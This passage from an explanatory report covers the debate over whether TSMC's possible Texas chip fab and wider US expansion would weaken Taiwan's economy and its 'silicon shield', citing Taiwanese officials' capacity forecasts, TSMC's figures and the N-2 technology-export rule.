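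No Taiwanese minister is known to have commented publicly on the Texas plan in October or November. The clearest official view is still Wu Cheng-wen's September remark that the choice belonged to TSMC's board. The ministry has not announced an application for a Texas investment, and its $44 billion total predates Wei's announcement.

This silence is not evidence of approval or opposition. Taiwan's review matters only when TSMC wants to transfer capital for the project, and TSMC could ask Texas for a tax break without transferring any.

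But the ministry was preparing for more Taiwanese factories in the United States. On 16 October, the day after Wei spoke, it said it planned to develop industrial parks there with private money and government help, at a cost of $2 billion to $4 billion each (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan plans U.S. industrial parks with private funding, government aid* (2026)). The February agreement calls for at least one such park, and for the American side to help find land and tax advantages. A park near Brazos County could solve part of TSMC's supplier problem in Texas, but one near Phoenix would strengthen its existing campus there.

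### Would expansion abroad weaken Taiwan?

Taiwanese critics of TSMC's expansion fear for the island's security as well as its economy. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to help Taiwan if it does. They call this the silicon shield. In March 2025, when TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling the company to Trump as a protection fee.

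The economic worry is that factories, suppliers and engineers will leave Taiwan together. Specialists TSMC sends to start a fab in Texas cannot help start one in Tainan at the same time. Suppliers that build plants in the United States may also invest less at home. Taiwan's $250 billion in credit guarantees could speed this up by helping companies expand abroad, at some risk to Taiwanese taxpayers.

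The Taiwanese government's main reply is that chip capacity in Taiwan is growing too. Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan despite the Arizona expansion (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). In January he forecast that Taiwan would have 85% of the two countries' combined capacity for advanced chips (5 nm and below) in 2030 and 80% in 2036.

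TSMC's own forecast for its newest technology is less favorable to Taiwan. Wei said in 2025, before the July addition and the Texas evaluation, that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond. To keep the overseas share at 30%, TSMC would have to add about 2.3 fabs in Taiwan for every fab of the same size abroad. Its current plans are close to that ratio, with about 70% of the new plants in Taiwan, but they include packaging plants and older nodes.

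One more Texas fab would therefore not change the balance much if TSMC kept building in Taiwan. If TSMC built six fabs in Texas, it would need about 14 more in Taiwan to keep the overseas share at 30%, and the island may not have enough electricity for them. If Taiwan couldn't power them, the new fabs abroad would take orders away from Samsung or Intel rather than replace production in Taiwan.

The N-2 rule does more to protect Taiwan's technological lead than to keep the world dependent on the island. If officials count N2 as the newest generation, even the strictest reading of the rule lets TSMC make 5 nm and older chips abroad. Those nodes brought in 59% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A country with enough fabs two generations behind could supply chips for most of its phones, cars and data centres for years, even if it lost access to the newest processors.

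But American fabs would struggle to operate for long without Taiwan. They rely on its research, its experienced engineers and some of its suppliers, and many of their chips still need packaging in Asia. A war that stopped TSMC's work in Taiwan would also cut far more production than Phoenix and one Texas fab could replace. By 2031 the United States would probably be less vulnerable to losing Taiwan's chips than it is now, but it would still have a strong economic interest in the island's safety.
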